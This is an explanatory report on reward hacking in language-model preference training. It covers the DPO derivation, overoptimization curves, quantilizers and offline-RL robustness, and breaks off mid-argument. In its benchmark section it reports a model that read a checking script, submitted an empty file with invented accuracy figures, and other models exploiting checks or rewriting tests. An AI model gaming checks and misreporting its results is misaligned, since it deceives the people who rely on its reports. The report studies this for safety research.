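# Reward hacking when language models learn from fixed preference data over long training

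## Learning from fixed data, and what reward hacking means there

A large language model first learns to continue text from a huge body of writing, most of which was not written as an example of a good answer. Developers then train it further so that its answers suit the people who will use it. They can use a fixed file collected beforehand, containing either answers written by people or pairs of answers with the better one marked. Or they can let the model produce new answers during training and score each one. Scoring new answers can lead to *reward hacking*, a well-known failure in which training raises the score without improving the answers. A fixed file seems safer because the model never tries something out and gets rewarded for it. How much safer it is, and whether that lasts as training lengthens, depends on how each method works.

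### Demonstrations and preference pairs

In supervised training on demonstrations, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in those responses. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, because it assigns a probability to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. This procedure doesn't rank responses against each other. It moves the policy toward what the demonstrators wrote, including their mistakes.

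Comparisons are often easier to collect than demonstrations. A labeller sees a prompt with two responses and marks one as better; call the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. To get from such marks to a number for quality, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that people choose between two responses with probability

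$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Two equally good responses split the votes evenly. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response about 73% of the votes, and a gap of 2.2 about 90%. Only the gap matters: adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

### A separate reward model, or none

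The older way to use the pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give preferred responses higher scores than rejected ones under the Bradley–Terry formula. They then let the policy write responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the policy to raise the score. They also charge the policy for moving away from where it started:

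$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, the model at the start of preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from.

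Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that developers can skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, derives a loss on the policy alone from the objective above in four steps.

Take a single prompt. The KL term is an average over the policy's own responses, and so is the reward term, so both fit under one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

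$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Next, define a distribution that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward,

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimize is then exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)-\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, the best policy is $\pi_r$ itself.

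This is not yet usable, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response and nobody can compute it. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Finally, put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt counts, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training, ask which policy makes the recorded labels most probable, and the DPO loss comes out:

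$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The term $\beta\log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ takes the place of the reward and is called the *implicit reward*. A DPO-trained policy therefore still defines a reward function, which anyone can compute by comparing the policy's probabilities with those of the reference. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form does not restrict which rewards DPO can represent. As long as the reference gives every response some probability, every reward function can be written this way, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

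The same labels push the policy much further from the reference when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the labels imply a 90% preference for one response in a pair. The two implicit rewards must then differ by $\ln 9$, so the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one must be $9^{1/\beta}$ times as high under the policy as under the reference. At $\beta=0.5$, the value in the paper's summarization runs, the factor is 81. At $\beta=0.1$, the paper's default elsewhere, it is about 3.5 billion, which is less extreme than it sounds for responses of hundreds of tokens but still a large change.

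Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one and gives most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. The loss is computed only on responses in the dataset.

### Offline, online and iterated training

DPO in this form is *offline preference learning*, which means that it trains on a fixed set of labelled comparisons and samples no new responses. RLHF with a reward model is *online training*, because the current policy keeps producing responses for the reward model to score, even if the human labels used to train the reward model are never updated. "Fixed data" can therefore mean that only the labels are fixed, or that both the labels and the responses are. Much of the disagreement about whether fixed data restrain reward hacking comes from writers using the term in these different senses.

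Iterated training lies between offline and online training. Developers collect responses from the latest policy, label them, train offline on the new dataset, and repeat. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes many versions, with labels from people, a stronger model, or the policy itself.

In the standard recipe for offline DPO, the reference policy generates the responses, so the data match the model at the start of training. In practice, the responses may come from another model. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used a public set of 170,000 dialogues whose responses came from a large model that they could not identify. They first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data. Such data can be *stale* from the first step, meaning that the recorded responses do not resemble what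 the policy would write, and they become staler as the policy changes.

### What counts as hacking

Reward hacking involves a *proxy reward*, the learned or recorded measure that training raises, and a *true reward*, the quality that people want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. In its example, the owner of a cleaning robot wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and values them equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward.

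The definition is provably strict. When all policies are considered, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every learned reward is hackable in this sense, so a developer can learn little about a particular training run from the label alone.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, which excludes trivial cases such as maximizing the negative of what people want. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieved. In preference training, the natural base policy is the reference policy.

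Under that threshold, a policy could lose most of its gains without counting as reward hacking. Writers on language models usually use a less demanding threshold, and this report does the same. Here, reward hacking means doing better on the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward flat or lower. *Overoptimization* is the related measured pattern in which true quality rises and then falls as optimization against the proxy continues.

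Reward hacking is closely related to ordinary *overfitting*, in which a model does well on the examples it trained on and worse on new examples from the same source. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target; here the measure is the score on a finite sample. Fresh comparisons from the same labellers reveal overfitting but may not reveal reward hacking, because a policy can agree with those labellers about every pair they are shown and still write worse responses of its own.

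Reward hacking is harder to define for DPO because there is no frozen score for the policy to exploit. The policy and the implicit reward are one object, so every update changes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that reward hacking is not well defined for methods of this type. One workable definition treats the recorded labels as the proxy. A DPO run then hacks its proxy when the policy fits the labels better and better while the quality of its own responses stalls or drops. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists DPO with reinforcement learning among the methods that push policies into a proxy's blind spots.

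### Measuring it without a reward model

Researchers cannot use the implicit reward to check itself, so they need an outside measure of quality, which they plot against KL. In one of the 2023 DPO experiments, the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier had produced the labels, so its scores could be used as the true reward. The researchers made 22 training runs with different settings and recorded the true reward and the KL every 100 steps.

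Summaries and dialogue have no such classifier. The usual measure there is a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's response to a fixed alternative, often one written by a human. The 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates judged by GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, against the square root of KL. A hump in that plot is the sign of overoptimization, but it does not by itself distinguish hacking from overfitting.

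A model used to judge outputs is also only a proxy for human preference. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4 against human volunteers on summaries, comparing DPO with a reinforcement-learning baseline. People chose the DPO summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points, and 54% when the prompt also asked for concision. The wording changed which method won because GPT-4 favored longer, more repetitive summaries. On single comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, so it was a usable judge with a known bias. But if the training labels share that bias, a policy that merely pads its answers will seem to improve. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, reports an extreme case in which one model judges another's output over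 many rounds, and the judge's score can keep rising while true quality falls.

KL is an imperfect measure of how much optimization has occurred. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting quality, and a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare different training methods, though it gave them clean trends within a single method.

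### Three faults in a proxy

A proxy can be wrong in three ways, and fixing the data affects them differently.

**Chance error** comes from having few or noisy labels. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the gain in proxy score splits between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, each point gained on the proxy brings half a point of true reward on average. The true reward still rises, so a decline in true quality must have another cause. More labels reduce chance error. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved them a lot, while making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making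 one.

**Wrong extrapolation** concerns responses unlike any in the data. If longer answers were always better among the labelled examples, a reward model may score a rambling ten-page answer higher still, even though people don't want answers that long. This error can make the policy's responses worse, because optimization moves the policy toward responses that the proxy scores wrongly. The scope for this error depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the dataset samples the responses that the policy would give. DPO doesn't query a reward model on unfamiliar responses, but its loss has no term for them either, so their probabilities change only as a side effect of training on the preference pairs.

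**Biased labels** are wrong in a consistent direction. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier robotics experiment in which a mechanical hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people judging it believed it was, so their labels were sincere but wrong. With more labels from the same people, a model only learns the error more precisely. Held-out labels share the error, so a test on held-out pairs doesn't reveal it.

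Training on a fixed dataset most directly addresses wrong extrapolation, because it never rewards a response from outside the dataset. It does not correct a bias already in the data. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly distinguish the misspecified rewards they study from offline reinforcement learning, where the problem is limited data coverage. They leave open whether offline algorithms could prevent reward hacking.

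### The gold-reward experiment of 2022

The standard picture of overoptimization comes from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who worked with models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the researchers held back a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized a policy against each proxy. Because the gold model could score every response, they could measure proxy and true reward separately.

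The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score, measured from the starting policy, with

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The constant $a$ sets the early gain, and they interpret $b$ mostly as the loss from wrong extrapolation. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, values chosen for easy arithmetic and not fitted to data, the slope $a-b-b\ln d$ reaches zero at $\ln d=1$. The gain therefore peaks at about 1.36 when $d=e$, which is a KL of $d^2\approx 7.4$. It falls to about 0.98 at a KL of 25 and to zero at $\ln d=2$, a KL of about 54.6. Beyond that, the policy is worse than when it started. Hacking would begin at a KL of about 54.6 under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and at about 7.4 under the looser one.

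The gain peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and falls to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$, which is about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, whatever the constants. The position of the peak is very sensitive to them. With $a=1$, halving $b$ from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to about 403. In the experiments, $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy model grew, while $a$ hardly changed. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score available at a given KL. It acted like stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

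The experiment tested online training on old labels rather than offline learning, because the labels were fixed but the policy wrote new responses throughout. In 2024, however, Rafailov and colleagues found that a curve of the same form also fits DPO-type methods. The gold model's labels were also correct by definition, so the experiment doesn't cover biased labels. And the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their evaluators deliberately. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the curve might no longer hold once models could do so. That caution has proved reasonable, since by April 2026 Wang and colleagues were able to list coding agents' rewriting of tests as an established form of hacking.

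### Three senses of "long"

The curve's horizontal axis is distance from the reference policy, and "long training" can increase that distance in several ways.

Developers can train for more steps on the same data, but the labels stay fixed while the policy moves away from the responses they describe. In the 2022 reinforcement-learning runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Its square root, $d$, therefore grew roughly in proportion to training time, so the hump has nearly the same shape whether plotted against $d$ or training time.

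They can instead run more rounds of labelling and training. Each round uses new responses, which improves coverage, and Gao and colleagues calculated that refreshed labels should delay the decline. But the new labels may be no better than the old ones, because a biased judge has the same bias in every round.

The task itself can also be long, as when a model works through an extended proof or edits a program over hundreds of actions. KL over a whole sequence is the sum of the KL at each step. A policy that differs from the reference by 0.05 nats per step is 1 nat away after 20 steps and 50 nats away after 1,000, without any further training. Its early actions also determine what it faces later, so it can end up in situations that are not in the dataset. Standard DPO compares whole responses, and Xiao and colleagues point out that a single mistake in a long chain of reasoning therefore counts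 against every step, including the correct ones.

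## The case that fixed data limit reward hacking

During online training, a policy can find an exploit by accident. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a trick that the reward model scores too highly, such as a confident tone that covers a missing step. A run that samples a million responses would produce the trick about a hundred times even if its frequency never changed. But every high score makes the trick more likely in the next batch, where it earns more high scores. The trick can become the policy's usual way of answering even if the policy has no understanding of the reward model.

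Offline preference learning breaks this loop. The policy generates no responses during training, so it gets no information about how the proxy would score its own outputs. A label can reward the trick only if a response in the dataset uses it. Somebody compared that response with another before training began, and the label stays the same however the policy changes. The loss rewards the policy only for shifting probability from some recorded responses to others.

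Developers can also inspect a fixed file before training. If the same model wrote 100,000 pairs, the trick would appear in about 20 of the 200,000 responses, and someone who knew what to look for could delete or relabel them. An online run keeps producing new responses, and the exploits that matter most may appear late, after the policy has changed.

Fixed data protect mainly against wrong extrapolation. This protection assumes that a policy trained only on recorded responses will keep writing similar ones. If it does, the remaining risk has an upper limit that can be calculated.

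### A ceiling on harm

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, derived such a limit for a decision rule called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal does not include avoiding a crash. A program that maximizes profit takes the most profitable action it can find, however extreme. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks these actions by the proxy, here profit, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

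The same rule applies to a file of demonstrations. If 10 of 10,000 recorded answers are harmful, the base rate of harm is 0.001. With $q=0.1$, a developer keeps the 1,000 answers with the highest proxy scores and trains the policy to imitate them. In the worst case, all 10 harmful answers are among those kept, and the rate of harm rises to 0.01. It can't rise further, because the file contains no more harmful answers. If the proxy score is unrelated to harm, about one harmful answer remains and the rate stays at about 0.001.

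In general, let $D(a)$ be the trusted probability of an action $a$, and let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the harm it does. The quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ is $D(a)/q$ for the actions it keeps and zero for the rest. It is therefore never more than $D(a)/q$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c].$$

The proxy doesn't appear in this bound, so the bound holds however bad the proxy is. Setting $q=1$ gives plain imitation, which adds no harm. As $q$ shrinks toward zero, the rule approaches ordinary maximization and the guarantee disappears. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that goes through Taylor's proofs, adds that no other rule achieves a higher proxy score under the same cap on the ratio $Q(a)/D(a)$. A developer who will accept at most a tenfold increase in expected harm therefore can't do better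 than $q=0.1$.

The bound is useful only if the trusted distribution is safe. If the base rate of harm is 0.2, a tenfold increase gives a limit of 2, but a probability can never exceed 1 anyway. The bound also requires that harm is never negative. Suppose half of the trusted actions do 1 unit of good and the other half do 1 unit of damage. The average harm is zero, so the limit is also zero, but a bad proxy could rank the damaging actions highest, and then every action in the top tenth would do damage.

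Finally, the trained policy has to stay within the cap on every action. A neural network trained to imitate 1,000 selected answers also generalizes from them, and may give other answers more probability than the cap allows. DPO's loss doesn't impose the cap. Even when each step is capped, the total increase over a long sequence of steps can be much larger. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post on the same forum, describes quantilizers as only theoretical so far. Fine-tuning on the best-scoring part of a fixed file is a rough, practical form of quantilizing, but it lacks the guarantee.

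### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Experiments with simulated robots provide the most surprising support for this view. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy from recordings of a robot's situations, actions and rewards, without controlling the robot during training. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) kept the recorded movements but replaced the rewards with zeros in one version, random numbers between 0 and 1 in another, and the negatives of the true rewards in a third. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, using 15 datasets of simulated running and hopping from the D4RL benchmark and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark.

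One of the D4RL robots, the hopper, has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. None of the wrong rewards encourages it to stay upright. Yet agents trained on them often moved much better than the policy that collected the data, and better than a policy trained to imitate the data. In some cases they also beat agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright longer.

Li and colleagues trace this to pessimism, the practice of assigning actions that are rare in the data a lower value than their estimates. They illustrate it with a small grid in which an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. The algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the estimated value of an action that appears $n$ times in the data, so an action recorded 100 times gets a tenth of the penalty of an action recorded once. Recordings ended when they touched the lava but could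 continue indefinitely at the key. The algorithm assumes the worst about anything after a recording ends, so the agent goes to the key, where the recordings continue. It reached the key under all three wrong rewards, while a policy that imitated the same data failed.

The researchers call this tendency a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, given a wrong reward $\tilde r$, approximately solves

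$$\max_{\pi}\ V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\ \text{staying within the data},$$

where $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy expects, with later rewards counting for less. The wrong reward still has an effect, but only on the choice among policies that stay where the data go. If all of those policies are good, a wrong reward can do little damage.

The robot-arm tasks come close to a direct test of reward hacking. Each dataset held 110 attempts, 10 by a scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with noise added to its actions. A failed attempt ran for the full 500 steps and a successful one ended early, so with random positive rewards a failure usually collected more reward than a success. An agent that only maximized the recorded reward would stall. The two algorithms with the strongest pessimism guarantees nevertheless produced agents that generally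 reached new goals about as often as imitation did, or more often. The data marked a success as a final state and a failure as an attempt cut off by the time limit, so pessimism penalized stalling.

The protection failed when agents could behave in many different ways and still stay within the data. On hopper and walker datasets collected by a mixture of policies, agents trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained on the true reward. Recordings of the half-cheetah, another simulated robot, all lasted exactly 1,000 steps, so their length did not indicate quality. There, wrong rewards mostly gave results no better than imitation. On a half-cheetah dataset that mixed mediocre and expert runs, performance dropped as the reward moved further from the true one. The choice of algorithm also mattered. One popular method failed almost completely on the walker with wrong rewards,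 even where longer recordings were clearly better.

These failures show that broad coverage, which reduces wrong extrapolation, also leaves more behaviour for a wrong reward to reinforce. Narrow data can help when it consists of expert demonstrations, because staying close to it means acting like an expert. Li and colleagues found that all five algorithms reached expert level from wrong rewards on the expert datasets for the walker and half-cheetah. But a preference dataset contains a rejected response for every preferred one, so staying within it doesn't guarantee good answers. Training on it depends more on the labels.

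Developers can deliberately narrow a dataset. In a further experiment, the researchers deleted every recorded step that had violated a safety constraint, then ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. In most tasks, the resulting agents did about as well as those trained with the best specialized safe-learning methods, but agents trained on one group of tasks that involved moving in circles still violated the constraints. For a language model, developers could similarly remove known exploits from the preference data, but this would protect only against exploits that somebody has noticed.

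### Why good behaviour may say little about the reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) reported a similar result in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They wanted to test methods that learn a reward from human comparisons, so they needed tasks in which a better reward led to a better policy. On many standard offline benchmarks, they could replace all the rewards with zeros or a single constant and still get a policy about as good as the true reward gave, or better, so those benchmarks can't distinguish an accurate learned reward from a useless one.

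Both results suggest that offline training can produce a well-behaved policy despite a bad reward, which makes good behaviour weaker evidence that the reward is right. The developer's labels may be accurate, or they may be flawed in ways that the dataset kept from affecting the policy. The difference will matter if the same labels are later used to train a reward model for online training, where the policy can produce responses the dataset doesn't cover.

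Li and colleagues propose deliberately training agents on wrong rewards and measuring how well they still perform. Their index divides the best achievable score by the gap between that score and the worst result from the three wrong rewards. If the best score is 100 and the worst wrong-reward agent gets 90, the index is 10, and performance depends mostly on the dataset. If that agent gets 20, the index is 1.25, and performance depends heavily on the reward. Developers could run a comparable check on a preference file by shuffling its labels and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

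Shin and colleagues found that the reward did matter when the data varied a lot or came from several tasks. Preference datasets for language models are usually like this, with prompts on thousands of subjects and responses of very different quality. The robot results therefore apply more plausibly to narrow sets of demonstrations than to broad collections of comparisons.

Their new tasks also show how far an offline policy can depart from the recorded behaviour. In one, the dataset contained only short trips by a simulated robot between random points in a small grid maze. People compared pairs of recorded segments and preferred those that went counterclockwise. The agent learned to circle the whole maze repeatedly by joining pieces of separate trips, although no recording contained a complete circuit. People wanted this behaviour, but if the reward favoured an unwanted one, an agent could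 assemble it from recorded pieces in the same way, even though it can't try out an exploit offline.

### Limiting the policy while letting it experiment

A fixed dataset stops the policy from experimenting, and a cautious algorithm keeps it close to recorded behaviour. Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, tested a method that keeps the policy close but lets it experiment. They first trained a reward model on comparisons between recorded clips, and a second network to imitate the recorded actions. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then searched for a policy that scored well on the reward model, but at every step the policy could choose only actions within a fixed distance of the imitator's choice. A high enough reward can outweigh a KL penalty, but it cannot override this limit.

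The researchers built nine preference datasets from D4RL, each with a million pairs of 20-step clips and labels generated from the true reward. On D4RL's scale, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, their method averaged about 74 across the nine datasets, while imitation alone averaged 49. The same two-step procedure averaged 59 with a KL penalty and 58 without any restraint. A standard offline algorithm trained on the true rewards averaged 81. On the most mixed hopper dataset, however, the researchers' method scored 47 against 53 for the KL penalty, with a wide margin of error.

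The training curves are more direct evidence about hacking. In the examples Xu and colleagues plot, the learned reward and the true reward follow the same trend under the hard limit. With a KL penalty or no restraint, the two sometimes move in opposite directions, so the policy improves on the learned reward while getting worse at the task. The researchers chose these examples as representative. Their benchmark scores are for the best policy each method found at any point in training, so the scores leave out any later decline, which a study of long training would need to measure.

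The method is only partly offline, despite the paper's title. The labels are fixed, but the agent acts in the simulator throughout the second step, and the reward model scores the actions it tries. The experiment therefore tests the limit on actions, and its success suggests that such a limit can restrain hacking even while the agent continues to learn by trial and error. It is not evidence that fixed data would give the same protection without the limit.

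### Offline rounds and online training in language models

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) compare online training of language models with iterated training in offline rounds, using a family of methods that includes DPO. They consider the iterated version "much less likely" to produce reward hacking, because the number of rounds is usually below ten. In their own runs, online training gave the model more opportunities for reward hacking. A 70-billion-parameter model went through up to 250 updates in an online run and wrote new responses before each one, whereas only three versions of the policy wrote responses in the repeated offline runs.

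The figure behind the claim covers only online training. As in the 2022 gold-reward experiment, a large reward model stood in for the human judge. The researchers trained a smaller reward model on preference data labelled by the large one, then trained a policy online against the smaller model. The smaller model's scores for the policy kept rising while the large model's scores fell. The researchers didn't plot an offline run for comparison. In their repeated offline rounds, the large model itself labelled each new batch, so there was no flawed proxy for the policy to exploit. The claim that offline rounds are safer is therefore reasonable, but it hasn't been measured directly.

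A win rate in the same study is the share of held-out prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model to its starting point, so 50% means no improvement.

| Training | Source of the reward | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Offline DPO | The judge's recorded preferences | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Online training | The judge itself | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online training | A reward model learned from recorded preferences | 57.3% | 52.9% |

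Offline DPO, which used only the recorded preferences, did much better than online training against a learned reward model. This supports the view that scoring new responses with a flawed proxy is harmful. But online training did best of all when the judge supplied the scores directly, so producing new responses wasn't harmful in itself. The learned reward model was the weak point, and Sun and colleagues say that simply training one on the preference data was probably not enough.

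The setting also favoured offline training. The starting model had written the recorded responses, so the data matched that model's own output when training began, and the offline runs made only one pass over them. The researchers used the judge's scores on separate prompts to choose the best saved version of each model. A developer with only a fixed preference file couldn't do that, and choosing this way would hide a decline late in training. The results show that offline DPO can be the better use of a fixed set of labels in a short run, but they don't show what happens in a long one.

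### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

More recent evidence comes from finished models using tools. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, in a sandbox where both shortcuts and honest solutions were possible. One job was to train a classifier and report its accuracy. DeepSeek's R1-Zero read the checking script and worked out that the script never opened the classifier file. It then submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

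R1-Zero exploited such weaknesses in 13.9% of runs (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.5%), the highest rate of the 13 models. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, did so in 0.6% (0.1% to 2.6%), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The exact figures for V3 are less reliable. On the sample sizes that Thaman states, its overall rate amounts to one or two runs. The paper also lists rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 in each of four task families, although a single exploit in samples of that size would be more than 1% of a family's runs.

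This comparison is between V3, which was post-trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero, which was post-trained with reinforcement learning alone. Thaman describes V3's post-training as focused on supervised fine-tuning, but DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 describes a reinforcement-learning stage after the supervised one. For R1-Zero, released in January 2025, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with automatic rewards for correct answers and proper formatting and no demonstrations beforehand. Neither model learned only from fixed preference pairs, so the comparison does not test fixed data against online training.

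The two recipes differ in more than the amount of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero may exploit weaknesses because it had so much reinforcement learning, or because it never trained on examples of how an assistant should carry out a task. Thaman therefore reports an association between post-training dominated by reinforcement learning and a higher rate of exploits, but doesn't claim to have isolated the cause. A test of offline training would need two models trained from the same base on the same labels, one offline and the other online.

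Results for other companies' models suggest the same conclusion but have the same limitation. OpenAI's GPT-4o exploited weaknesses in 0.9% of runs, and its reasoning model o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, did so in 11.8%. But the models with low rates were also trained with reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, produced no exploits on the standard tasks. A developer can therefore get a low rate without giving up online training.

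The low rates also depended on how hard the tasks were to complete honestly. Thaman made the tasks harder with more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but left the shortcuts unchanged. V3's rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9% and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8%, although that increase is too small to be statistically reliable for a single model.

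## The case that fixed preference data can still be exploited

In offline preference learning, the policy never gets a reward for a new response, but it can still become more likely to give one. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so if training makes the recorded responses less likely overall, responses that nobody has compared become more likely overall.

DPO's loss doesn't prevent a policy from moving probability to responses outside the recorded pairs, because it depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards in each pair. Suppose the reference policy gives both responses in a pair a probability of 20%. A policy that gives the preferred response 40% and the rejected one 4% has the same loss on that pair as a policy that gives them 5% and 0.5%, since the ratio is 10 in both cases. The first policy leaves 56% for all other responses, and the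 second leaves 94.5%.

### Many policies with the same loss

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues showed how general this problem is. They write each comparison as a vector $q_i$ with one entry for every possible combination of prompt and response. The entry is $+1$ for the preferred response, $-1$ for the rejected one and 0 for everything else. If $v$ is the vector of log-ratios $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, the DPO loss becomes

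$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i \log\sigma\big(\beta\, q_i^{\top}v\big).$$

This is a logistic regression with one row for each comparison and one unknown for each possible response. The dataset in their summarization experiments had 92,000 comparisons. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about $10^{94}$ possible responses of just 20 tokens. Many changes to $v$ therefore leave every $q_i^{\top}v$ the same and don't affect the loss. The probabilities must still sum to one, but those of unseen responses can change to make up any difference.

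Their smallest example has one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset contains two comparisons with opposite results: $y_1$ beat $y_2$ once, and $y_2$ beat $y_1$ once. Nobody compared $y_3$ with anything. Assume that the reference gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, and let $g$ be the gap between their implicit rewards. The total loss is

$$-\log\sigma(g)-\log\sigma(-g),$$

which is lowest at $g=0$, where it equals $2\ln 2\approx 1.39$. Any policy that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability reaches this minimum. The policy $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ does, and so does $(0.01, 0.01, 0.98)$, which almost always gives the response that nobody has judged.

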